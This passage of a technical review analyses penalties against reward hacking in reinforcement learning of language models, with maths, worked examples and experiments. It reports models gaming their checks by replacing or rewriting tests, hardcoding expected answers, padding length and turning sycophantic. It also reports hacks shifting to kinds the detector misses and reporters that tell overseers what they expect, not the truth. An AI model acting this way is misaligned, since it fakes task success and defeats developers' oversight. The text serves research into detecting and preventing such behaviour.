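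Reinforcement learning on language models usually meets all three preconditions. Policy-gradient training reinforces a substitute hack as readily as the original, even though it doesn't plan. Programs are a rich domain, as the variety of fake tests in the LeetCode task showed. The reward minus a penalty is still a proxy, so the hackability theorem applies to it too.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the new optimum is the strategy "nearest" to $X$. That optimum is whichever unpenalised strategy scores highest, and it need not resemble $X$ at all. There is still some reason to expect a resemblance after reinforcement learning, because updates that reinforced $X$ before the penalty will often have made similar strategies more likely too, so that the policy samples one of them sooner than an unrelated hack.

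In the discussion below the entry, the researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic view but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise a goal minus an improvised list of bad solutions, because such a design looked doomed to him. But training with a penalty for detected hacks has this form, and how well it can work depends on the detector.

### When a hack loses to honest work

Let honest work earn $R_0$ on average and let a hack earn $R_0+\Delta R$. A detector flags the hack with probability $r$, its recall for that hack, and flags honest work with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. Each flag costs $\lambda$. The hack then earns $R_0+\Delta R-\lambda r$ on average and honest work earns $R_0-\lambda f$, so the hack loses only if

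$$\lambda(r-f)>\Delta R.$$

A penalty can make honest work score higher than the hack only if the detector flags the hack at a higher rate, $r$, than the rate $f$ at which it flags honest work. Even a slight difference is enough if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large, but a larger $\lambda$ also increases the penalty on honest work that is wrongly flagged.

The same expression appears in the economics of crime. In the standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe it, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as much as acquitting a guilty one. Either error narrows the difference between the punishment a criminal can expect and what everyone else can expect.

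Suppose honest work earns 0.3 on average, with $f=0.05$. Hack A earns 1.0 and the detector catches it 80% of the time. Hack B earns 0.9 and the detector catches it 5% of the time. Their average scores after the penalty are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Hack A | Hack B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.895 | 0.295 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
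| 3 | −1.40 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Hack A scores below honest work once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.7/0.75\approx0.93$. Hack B scores exactly 0.6 more than honest work at every $\lambda$, because the detector flags B and honest work equally often. B overtakes A at a $\lambda$ of about 0.13, so B is already the best strategy over most of the range in which a developer would be raising $\lambda$ to get rid of A.

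The detector's measured recall may not reveal this. If 95% of the policy's current hacks are A and 5% are B, recall is about 76%. After the policy switches to B, recall falls to 5%. The condition has to hold for each hack the policy can find, and average recall on its current hacks doesn't establish that.

The penalty can also cause training to shift the policy towards B. Suppose the policy uses A in 90% of rollouts, honest work in 9% and B in 1%. Without a penalty, the average reward is about 0.94, so B is slightly below average and updates make it rarer. With $\lambda=1$, the average drops to about 0.21, and B has an average advantage of +0.64, compared with +0.04 for honest work.

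If honest attempts earn 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, each unflagged success still has a larger advantage than B. The policy may therefore improve at the task while B becomes more common, and $\Delta R$ shrinks as honest work earns more. In this example, honest work would have to earn more than 0.9 on average to do better than B.

The condition also gives a rough test of the penalty sizes researchers use. Wong and colleagues usually set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of honest examples in a validation set, and they made the penalty equal to the reward for correctness (3 points in the coding task). Suppose the false-positive rate stays at 5% during training, every program compiles, and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. Then $\Delta R=3(1-s)$, and the hack earns less on average than an honest attempt only if $r>1.05-s$. At a success rate of 30%, the detector has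 to catch more than 75% of hacks, and at 10% it has to catch more than 95%.

Wong and colleagues also tried halving and doubling this penalty. At a 30% success rate, doubling it lowers the required recall to 40%, while halving it raises the required recall to 145%, which no detector can meet.

Wong and colleagues used improved detectors to cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two tasks. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, however, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a penalised hack vanished but an undetected one appeared in about 26% of attempts. Results were similar whatever the size of the penalty.

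### What a larger penalty costs honest work

A false alarm lowers the reward by the full $\lambda$ for about one honest attempt in twenty and leaves the others unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, whereas it would if every honest attempt lost the same amount $\lambda f$.

A false positive from the detector can make the update push much harder against a correct answer than against a wrong one. For example, in a group of sixteen honest rollouts, five might be correct and get a reward of 1, while eleven are wrong and get 0. If the detector wrongly flags one of the correct answers and $\lambda$ is 3, that answer's reward falls to −2 and the group mean becomes 0.125. Its advantage is then −2.125, compared with +0.875 for each of the other correct answers and −0.125 for each wrong one. At a 5% false-positive rate, 56% of honest groups of sixteen contain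 at least one false positive.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem, because a single very low reward inflates the standard deviation. Without the false alarm, correct and wrong answers in this group differ by about 2.16 after the division. With the false alarm and a penalty of 100, unflagged correct answers differ from wrong ones by only about 0.04, so the update contains almost no information about which answers were right.

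False alarms are also unlikely to be random. A detector for test tampering may flag honest programs that include useful tests of their own. Suppose that this careful approach succeeds half the time and is flagged 30% of the time, while a cruder approach succeeds 30% of the time and is never flagged. The cruder approach scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.67, which is less than the penalty needed to defeat hack A.

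A large enough penalty can make it best to do nothing. If an empty answer earns 0 and the detector never flags it, honest work has to keep $R_0-\lambda f$ above 0. With the figures in the table, that limits $\lambda$ to less than 6. Combining this with the condition for defeating a hack gives a range of useful penalties,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{r-f}<\lambda<\frac{R_0}{f}.$$

This range exists only if $r/f$ is greater than $(R_0+\Delta R)/R_0$. That is, the ratio of the hack's flag rate to honest work's flag rate must be greater than the ratio of their rewards. Hack A earns 3.3 times as much reward as honest work and the detector flags it 16 times as often, so the useful range is wide, from 0.93 to 6. If the detector flagged A only 18% of the time, the range would shrink to between 5.4 and 6. With that range, a developer who halved the penalty from 10 to 5 would go straight from a policy that does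 nothing to one that hacks.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn of this jump for penalties on an agent's effects on its surroundings. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If they lower it in fixed steps, they may skip the useful range.

### Penalties on side effects and on kinds of solution

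An agent can sometimes avoid a side-effect penalty by undoing the good it has just done, which is called *offsetting*. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated agent 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and penalised differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under many versions of the penalty the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because the agent is penalised once for each change and reversing the change doesn't cancel the penalty. But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues cite an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase.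 The revised penalty counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and gives it no incentive to close the door behind it. They conclude that permitting only the useful kind of offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

Designers who can't list the bad solutions may try to penalise a general property those solutions share. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach for a model meant to answer questions truthfully. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the *predictor*, predicts what the cameras will show. Another, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

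Two different reporters do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into an answer. A *human simulator* computes what a person watching the predicted video would believe and outputs that. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds a false picture to the camera, the translator's answer is that the diamond was stolen, while the simulator's answer is that it is safe.

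Because both reporters fit the training answers perfectly, $\Delta R$ is zero. Any positive $\lambda$ then decides between them, and what matters is which of them has the larger penalty. (If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the simulator copies the mistake and the translator doesn't. In that case $\Delta R$ favours the simulator, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough to overcome it.)

One proposal is to penalise complexity. The translator should be simpler than the simulator, because it needs only a way of finding each human concept in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world.

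This penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human model takes 1,000 units to describe and translation from a small predictor takes 200. The translator then gets the smaller penalty. But if a very large predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, it may take many layers of translation to reach anything like "diamond". Describing that translation might take 5,000 units, while the human model still takes 1,000. The simulator now gets the smaller penalty, and raising $\lambda$ only widens the gap.

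Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it works well. A translator depends on the details of one particular predictor. For example, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor arranged differently. A simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way and would receive a larger penalty.

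A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and giving nonsensical answers when paired with any other. It then works with only that predictor, so its penalty is as low as possible, but it still reports what a person would believe. Storing the description adds little complexity to the reporter if the predictor is simple to describe. A simulation of physics, for example, can have an enormous number of variables that all obey the same few laws. Such a predictor is easy to describe but hard to translate, so adding a complexity penalty would not fix the proposal.

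This modified simulator is an $X'$ in Arbital's sense, and attempts to exclude it led to others. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals from a public contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Two proposals added a penalty for any reporter that could easily be changed into one that works with many predictors. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that changing it is as hard as building a new one. Other entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's state changes but the video does not, since a simulator would give the same answer each time. A simulator could still earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

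These counterexamples show that a reporter can have a low penalty and still be untruthful, but not that gradient descent would find such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues deliberately required a method to work however the predictor represents the world. They were least sure of their case against penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while a simulator has to carry out the human model's reasoning from scratch. They could not rule out some set of training questions on which the translator would always take less computation time.

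### Learning the whole class from a few penalties

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system could learn from patches instead of merely obeying them. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and they add a patch each time. The robot could work out what these patches have in common and stop breaking vases of any colour. Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise white vases wherever they are and in any light. He hoped that varied enough patches might teach a system restrictions quite unlike any of them, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the system would learn to manipulate people instead.

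Arbital's entry already addresses this reply, arguing that examples probably won't be enough. The set of poisonous molecules, for instance, has a very complicated shape even though a single word names it, so a list of examples is unlikely to pin down its boundary. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the forbidden class is simple for the learner. Modern language models have been trained on a great deal of text about cheating, so they may have easy access to a broad concept of it, which a system starting from nothing would lack.

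Even so, the learner may settle on a different rule. For vases, the broad rule is simpler than a list of colours, so a preference for simple rules favours it. Training with a detector, however, penalises only rollouts that the detector flags. The rule "avoid whatever the detector flags" therefore fits the penalties perfectly, just as the human simulator fits its training answers, and it may be as simple as "don't cheat".

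It also matters whether the detector or the policy generalises. Suppose a detector trained on hack A also flags half of all B hacks, so its recall for B is 0.5. A penalty above $0.6/0.45\approx1.33$ then stops B from scoring highest. If only the policy generalises, the penalty condition is unchanged and B still scores highest. Updates against A may also make B less likely, because the two hacks share parameters, but this effect ends once A disappears and there is nothing left to penalise.

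B can then return, but the rarer it has become, the longer this takes. In the earlier two-behaviour model, a rare hack made a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times longer to take over, and training may well finish before it does. So Arbital's argument could be correct about the optimum even if Armstrong's hope is correct about the model that developers actually get.

To test the two views against each other, researchers would need several hacks that start out equally common and earn similar rewards. They would penalise some and leave others unflagged, while counting all of them with a separate test. They would also need a comparison run without penalties, since an unflagged hack may spread anyway, and would have to keep training long after the penalised hacks had vanished. If Arbital is right, the unflagged hacks should end up more common than in the comparison run, with a larger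 increase in models that are better at finding them. If Armstrong is right, the unflagged hacks should become rarer as researchers penalise more varied hacks, and stay rare as models become more capable.

Existing results cover only parts of this. The undetected hack that Ward and colleagues observed supports Arbital's argument. However, in six small artificial tasks, they found that confining the effects of flagged hacks to removable parameters also suppressed unflagged ones. Related hacks can therefore share enough of a model's internals to be removed together.

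*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured transfer between more distant kinds of hack. Training a model to exploit a coding reward raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised coding hacks from 4.2% to 28.3%. The study also scored detectors by how likely they were to rank a random hack above a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors transferred better between sycophancy and padding answers for length, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, than to or from coding, where they scored 0.55 to 0.62.

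Hack B earned three times as much reward as honest work, so a useful penalty exists only if the detector flags Hack B more than three times as often as honest work. If a detector's outputs for hacks and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a score of 0.76 flags about 26% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, which is about five times as often as it flags honest answers. A detector with a score of 0.6 flags about 10% of hacks at the same false-positive rate, which is only twice as often and therefore too low.

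Developers can combine patching with generalisation from training examples. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, describes both. The developers made training examples from hacks they had observed and found that these improved the model's alignment. They also had an agent search their software-repair environments for new exploits. It found many that they had not seen during training, and they continued until it could find no more. Because the same models received both treatments, we cannot tell from their later behaviour how far the examples alone would have generalised.

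## Experiments with penalties on detected hacks

Developers rarely know in advance how much reward a hack will gain or how often a detector will flag it, so researchers have built tasks with known loopholes, where they can count hacks exactly and vary the detector.

### Perfect and imperfect detectors on LeetCode

Wong, Engels and Nanda first compared remedies for the LeetCode hack in December 2025. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added the medical chat task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 problems, none of which it could already solve every time, and tested it on 113 others. They ran each kind of training with three different random seeds. The test prompts used ten different names for the grading function, so a model that had only memorised the name `run_tests`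 would not count as having learned the hack.

Without any remedy, the trained models hacked in about 79% of their test answers. In another 14% they replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked in about 0%. To succeed, a remedy had to produce no more hacking than these models and at least as many correct programs.

Wong and colleagues tried two ways of using a detector: the 3-point penalty, and filtering before they calculated the advantages.

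The first detector was perfect because it ran the original tests. With it, penalties reduced hacking to about 0% and filtering to 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than the loophole-free models, a gain that Wong and colleagues could not explain.

The remaining 0.9% arose even though filtering had kept every hack out of the updates, because filtering had not removed correct programs that also replaced the tests. Those programs still earned the full reward, so replacing the tests became more common, and some of the programs that did so were wrong. The penalty did not apply to the correct programs either, but it pushed the policy away from replacing the tests each time a wrong program did it.

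To imitate weaker detectors, Wong and colleagues flipped the perfect detector's label on a random 10% or 30% of rollouts. At both levels, penalties prevented hacking better than filtering did but reduced coding skill more. With the 90% accurate detector, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across all three.

By the penalty condition, hacking and honest work should have about the same expected reward at the start of training. The 90% detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, so a 3-point penalty lowers the expected reward for hacking by 2.4 points more than it lowers the expected reward for honest work. That cancels the hack's lead of $3(1-s)$ when the honest success rate $s$ is 20%, and Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems at the start.

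By the same calculation, the 70% detector should have done worse, since honest attempts would have to succeed 60% of the time to beat the hack. Yet only one penalty run ended with hacking above 20%, and that run used the 90% detector. The training runs may have been too short. At a 20% success rate, the hack earns on average 2.4 points more than an honest attempt without a detector, and 1.2 points more with the 70% detector. False alarms also raise the standard deviation of honest rewards from 1.2 to about 1.8, and this version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Together, these effects should make the hack spread about a third as fast. Without a remedy, the hack took over after 80 to 100 steps, so with the 70% detector it might have needed 240 to 300, but training stopped at 200.

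### A probe and a model as detectors

Wong and colleagues also built two detectors that do not run the original tests. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on those of the original Qwen3-4B as it processed examples of hacks and honest answers. The other was a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer and returned 1 for a hack or 0 for an honest one.

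None of the three runs with the probe and a penalty learned to hack, and each contained at most three hacks among its 51,200 rollouts. One of the three runs with the probe and filtering learned to hack.

The judge was much less reliable. It flagged roughly 85–95% of hacks, but it was right about only half of the rollouts during training. The penalty still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three filtering runs, and both remedies made it much worse at coding.

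Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will prevent hacking. The probe classified about 80% of rollouts correctly in the penalty runs, yet it prevented hacking better than the 90% detector. Since those runs contained almost no hacks, nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms, on about one honest rollout in five. The 90% detector's errors were random, so it missed a tenth of hacks of every kind. A probe tends to classify similar answers the same way, so it may catch the most common hack almost every time. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may also have detected early signs of hacking. With only three runs for each detector, the difference could also be chance.

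In the runs that ended in hacking, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten, but there were too few such runs to establish a cause.

Detector accuracy was a better predictor of coding skill. Its correlation with the share of problems solved after training was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for filtering. At equal accuracy, models trained with filtering solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under filtering wastes a sample, whereas under a penalty it makes every part of an honest program less likely, because GRPO gives the whole rollout a single advantage.

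The final hacking rate had no significant relationship with the detector's accuracy. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40–60%, so an average over three runs, such as the 15% for the 90% detector, may not match any single run.

The study also tested *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the hack to the training prompt and removes that request when the model is used. The protection was partial and varied widely from run to run.

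### Two ways for the remedy to fail

The penalty run with the 90% detector failed because the penalty was too small. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of all rollouts. A flagged hack kept the 0.5 points for a correctly formatted code block and an unflagged one earned 3.5, so the average hack earned $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$, still more than the 0.5 that most failed programs earned. Wong and colleagues calculated that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average hack to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from each program wrongly flagged as a hack.

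One of the probe's filtering runs failed because too few rollouts were left. The probe eventually flagged more than half of each batch, and correct programs were rare. The few hacks it missed therefore made up most of the high-scoring rollouts still in the update, and hacking took over within a few steps.

Both failures can occur in a single group of sixteen rollouts. In this invented example, twelve are hacks, four are honest failures, and the detector flags ten of the hacks. The last column below gives the sum of the advantages of all the hacks in the update, divided by the number of rollouts in the update.

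| Remedy | Rollouts in the update | Advantage of a missed hack | Advantage of a flagged hack | Push towards hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| Filtering | 6 | +2.00 | none | +0.67 |
| Penalty of 3 | 16 | +2.63 | −0.38 | +0.09 |
| Penalty of 4 | 16 | +3.25 | −0.75 | −0.06 |

If the software averages over the rollouts that remain, filtering pushes the policy towards hacking slightly more than doing nothing does. The 3-point penalty removes most of that push, and the 4-point penalty reverses it. Filtering would do better earlier in training, when hacks are rare and the detector removes nearly all of them. Once hacks are common, a detector with the same recall misses many more hacks.

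### Hacks learned from fine-tuning data

The LeetCode hack was rare at first, and reinforcement learning made it more common. *Countdown-Code*, published in March 2026, studied hacks that a model learns earlier, from the examples used to fine-tune it.

The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model returns one file containing the problem and its expression, and another containing the test that checks them. The proxy objective rewards the model if the returned test passes, with a small additional reward for formatting. The true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. The model can hack the task by rewriting the test or by changing the numbers or the target.

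The fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* collected about 16,000 of the model's answers and kept the 15,599 that passed their tests. This common filtering method also keeps successful hacks. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it had sometimes rewritten the test, and about 1.2% of the examples kept, fewer than 200, were hacks of this kind.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to peaks of 80–90%, although neither model had learned to hack from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed close to zero even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

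A further experiment varied the share of hacks while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples. Hacking began earlier when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the examples than when they made up 5%. The growth model predicts this if more hack examples raise the starting probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three versions ended at a hacking rate of about 80%, but in Qwen2.5-3B the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, well below the others. The simple growth model does not explain that gap.

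The examples also affected which hack the model used. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked by rewriting the test in nearly every case, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

### Penalties compared with clean data

*Countdown-Code* tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to hacking. Its penalty took an amount $p$ from the reward of each hack:

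$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the test passes and the expression is right}\\ 1-p & \text{if the test passes and the expression is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if the test fails}\end{cases}$$

The study used penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The other remedies were removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data, inoculation prompting, and adding an instruction to each prompt not to change the test.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward | What the developer needs |
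|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | Rises to about 0.78 | An exact check of each example, once |
| Penalty | Below 20%, and lower for larger penalties | Recovers and keeps rising | A detector for every rollout |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers | A description of the loophole |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Settles near 0.40 | A list of forbidden changes |
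| Stricter instruction | Below 20% | Falls to zero | A list of forbidden changes |

The instructions reduced hacking fastest, but the model also solved fewer problems. Clean data and penalties reduced hacking without this drop. Clean data gave the highest true reward, probably because the policy had no hacks to unlearn.

The penalties worked even though each left a hack with more reward than a failed attempt. With a perfect detector, honest work gets more reward than the hack on average when its success rate exceeds $1-p$. A penalty of 0.75 requires a success rate above 25%, which a trained model can reach easily. A penalty of 0.25 requires a rate above 75%, which the model only just exceeded with clean data, at 78%. On a problem that the model can never solve, the hack still gets more reward than an honest attempt under any of these penalties. Raising $p$ to 1 would remove that incentive,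 but training would then use the true reward, which developers usually cannot compute.

In this task, a developer can apply the penalty without knowing the true reward. A wrong expression can pass only if the model has edited something, so comparing the returned files with the originals catches every hack. The comparison would also flag a correct expression returned with an altered test, which the formula does not penalise. In ordinary software work, a model can hack in ways that such a comparison would miss, such as by writing a program with special cases for the test inputs.

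*Countdown-Code* tested whether the cheating carried over to two sets of programming problems not used in training, HumanEval and a LeetCode collection. The prompts included up to three of each problem's tests and kept the rest hidden. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then looked for cheating among the solutions that passed the visible tests. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

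| Problems | Cheating, no penalty in training | Cheating, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LeetCode | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on HumanEval at a rate of 0.03, so the penalty did not undo the whole increase. The transfer is still notable because the model cheated on HumanEval mostly by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its programs, a behaviour the penalty had never applied to. In training, it had rewritten the checking function instead.

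This looks like evidence for Armstrong's hope that a model can learn a broad rule from a narrow penalty. But the penalised model also hacked much less during training, so it may have had a weaker tendency to carry over. Testing the clean-data model on the same problems would help to separate these explanations. If it cheated as much as the penalised model, the penalty probably only stopped the tendency from growing.

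### Penalties written during training

The designers of the LeetCode and arithmetic tasks knew which hack to look for, but in open-ended tasks a reward model may give high scores to habits that nobody has thought to list. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Dynalize, a method that looks for these habits and adds penalties for them while the policy is still training.

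Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent rollouts and their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those. It can then add one penalty to the list by describing the flaw in words. It needs examples of the flaw from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects descriptions that an existing penalty already covers. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled rollouts shows the flaw.

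The reward for an answer at training step $t$ is

$$R_t=S-\lambda n_t,$$

where $S$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of behaviours on the current list that the smaller model finds in the answer. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The reward model turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Half a point corresponds to a probability of 62%, so a single penalty cancels a fairly modest preference. An answer with four flaws loses 2 points, which corresponds to 88%.

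Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. Separate benchmarks, both scored by language models, stood in for the true reward. MindEval simulates conversations with patients and scores them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Average late in training | Final score | Reward-model score |
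|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone showed the usual pattern, in which benchmark scores fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. Much of its benchmark lead late in training came from avoiding that decline. Keeping the best checkpoint from ordinary training would have closed about two-thirds of the gap in counselling and three-fifths in stories, although a developer would need a benchmark to find that checkpoint. Dynalize also reached higher peak benchmark scores than ordinary training, so it did more than delay the decline.

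The counselling gains were uneven. Late in training, Dynalize scored 3.66 against 2.52 on whether replies were natural and not formulaic, but gained only 0.19 to 0.35 on each of the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy. About half of the overall improvement therefore came from the criterion closest to what the penalties targeted. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges gave Dynalize similar or larger leads on the same conversations.

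Several of the habits that Dynalize penalised became very common without it. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the behaviours on Dynalize's list, with an average of more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two when Dynalize was used. Most of these habits are harmless in a single answer and are faults only when repeated, so a detector that checks one answer at a time has no clear basis for flagging them.

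### A list of penalties that keeps growing

Dynalize added twenty penalties over the counselling run and fifteen over the story run. Rarer behaviours disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, and Dynalize then removed their penalties from the list. The most common behaviours became much less frequent but persisted at low rates until the end. These included asking several questions at once, opening with conversational filler, and telling patients what they had realised before the patients had said it themselves. Their penalties stayed in place, so the list tended to grow.

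The penalty condition suggests why some behaviours persist. If a habit sometimes adds more to the reward model's score than the half-point penalty removes, it still increases the net reward in those conversations, even when the judge catches it every time. A habit that adds less can also persist if the judge often misses it, because the average penalty is then below half a point. Some uses may also be appropriate, since a counsellor occasionally has good reason to ask two questions together.

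The counselling list also contains near-duplicates. The penalties added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 all concern unrequested explanations of how a technique or symptom works. The policy may have repeatedly shifted to slightly different ways of lecturing patients, as the argument about nearest unblocked strategies would predict. Or GLM 5.2 may have described the same fault five times, and the duplicate check missed the repeats. In that case, one lecture could incur several penalties, and $\lambda$ would in effect grow during training for that fault alone.

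A test with a new reward model gives clearer evidence of substitution. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies, each with a high-scoring reply that incurred no penalty and another that incurred at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model to prefer the unpenalised replies. A policy trained on the new reward model alone still improved on MindEval and then declined. When they ran Dynalize with the new model, most of the penalties it found were not on the first list.

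The new reward model predicted people's preferences on a test set with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the old one. It was impossible to tell from these figures that the policy would exploit both models, or that it would do so in different ways. Training on multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient didn't prevent the decline either, even though the policy had to continue from its own earlier replies.

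Dynalize requires a judge to read every rollout, and it can add a penalty to its list only after the policy has begun to show the behaviour. The main counselling comparison uses one run of each kind. Outsiders cannot repeat it because its patient conversations are private and its reward model is proprietary. The prompts and reward model for the stories, however, came from LitBench, a published collection.

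### Penalties on length

Length is the oldest target for these penalties. Reward models often score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early paper on the link between length and reward. Some remedies changed the reward model itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) mentions a reward model with two output heads, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that score length and accuracy separately. The survey also describes CoLD, which combines an explicit length penalty with a learned estimate of the reward model's bias.

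The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,343. The paper's method rescales each reward according to length instead of subtracting a fixed amount. With this method, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew longer and then shorter during training, which suggests that the model first used the extra length to improve and later learned to drop the excess.

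How steeply the penalty rises matters too. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions shown in a video. Here the reward was a fixed formula and not a reward model. It ignored synonyms and gave credit for matching the right emotions, so the model learned to list many words in the hope that some would match. Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by one of three factors whenever the model listed more words, $n$, than the correct answer contained, $m$:

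| Factor | Value for 8 words when the answer has 4 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $\log m/\log n$ | 0.67 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three penalty factors stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The penalty appeared to lower the test score slightly, but this may not be a real loss, because the test used the same kind of formula as the reward and the unpenalised model's 68.39 may include credit for its extra guesses. In repeated runs, models trained with the two milder factors scored almost the same.

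A program can count words without error, so a length penalty can catch every answer outside a set length, but length is only a symptom of the hack. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a model for images and text that learned to give answers that were too short, rather than too long, and often incomplete. A length-based penalty on incorrect answers only stabilised the length without reducing the reward for short correct answers.

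*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared how the lengths of a model's reasoning and final answers changed with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning hardly changed. With it, both grew at a moderate pace. The penalty therefore seems to have shifted effort from padding the answer to working out the problem.

Other substitutions are less desirable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, and the retrained counselling reward model fits that description. Sometimes the problem is better fixed outside the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which the median answer kept getting longer after correctness stopped improving. It recommends changing how training averages the loss over tokens, so that extra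 tokens bring no extra credit, and setting a hard limit on length as a backstop.

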